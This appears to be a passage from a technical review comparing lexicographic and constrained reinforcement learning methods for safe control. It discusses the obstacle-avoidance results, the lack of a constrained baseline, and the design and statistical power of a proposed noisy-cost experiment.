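Only the full method avoided the obstacle, but it had the lowest score for staying on the map, so a strict lexicographic ranking of these averages would put it last. Qiu and colleagues count a score of 98 as a success because they attribute the shortfall to leftover exploration. This is reasonable, but it means they judge a lexicographic method by a threshold.

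Two further tests added a second goal and swapped the priorities of the two goals. The full method completed every objective in both tests. Without the random choice of objective, the agent scored higher on the less important goal each time. Qiu and colleagues explain that early runs covered only part of the map, which biased the estimates of which directions were safe for higher priorities. The method then accepted updates it should have ruled out, and the agent collected even more data near the less important goal.

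None of these tests included a constrained method, so they cannot show that lexicographic learning is better than constrained learning. LPPO uses multipliers, and Qiu and colleagues blame its failures on its sensitivity to how those multipliers are set. However, LPPO's limit is computed during training, whereas a constrained learner would be given one. The only noise added was Gaussian, applied to the agent's state after training on the one-goal map. The full method still avoided the obstacle, but it was the only method tested this way, at a single noise level and with no noise added to the cost signal.

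### A test with controlled noise

We searched for an experiment that adds controlled noise to the cost and trains both constrained and lexicographic learners, but found none. The Space Traders experiments varied random error by changing the learning rate, but they did not include a constrained learner.

Such an experiment would need to separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the training method. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) shows why this is difficult. Its learner first finds the safest policy it can, then adjusts a multiplier until the policy reaches a chosen level of safety. The learner chose more conservative routes than dynamic programming, which solves the problem from a known model. The paper suggests this may be because the learner started from the safest policy. If so, the starting point can affect the result even when the final objective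 is an ordinary constraint.

An engineer could first use exact costs to find the lowest cost that training can reach, then add the chosen slack to set the constrained learner's limit. The constrained and lexicographic learners would use the same network and training algorithm. The engineer could then add random error or bias to the costs used in training, while judging every final policy by its true cost.

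Comparing the two approaches also requires many training runs. Suppose one method breaks the limit in 10% of runs and the other in 40%. With ten runs of each, as in the 2022 comparison, a standard exact test at the 5% level would detect the difference only about 15% of the time.
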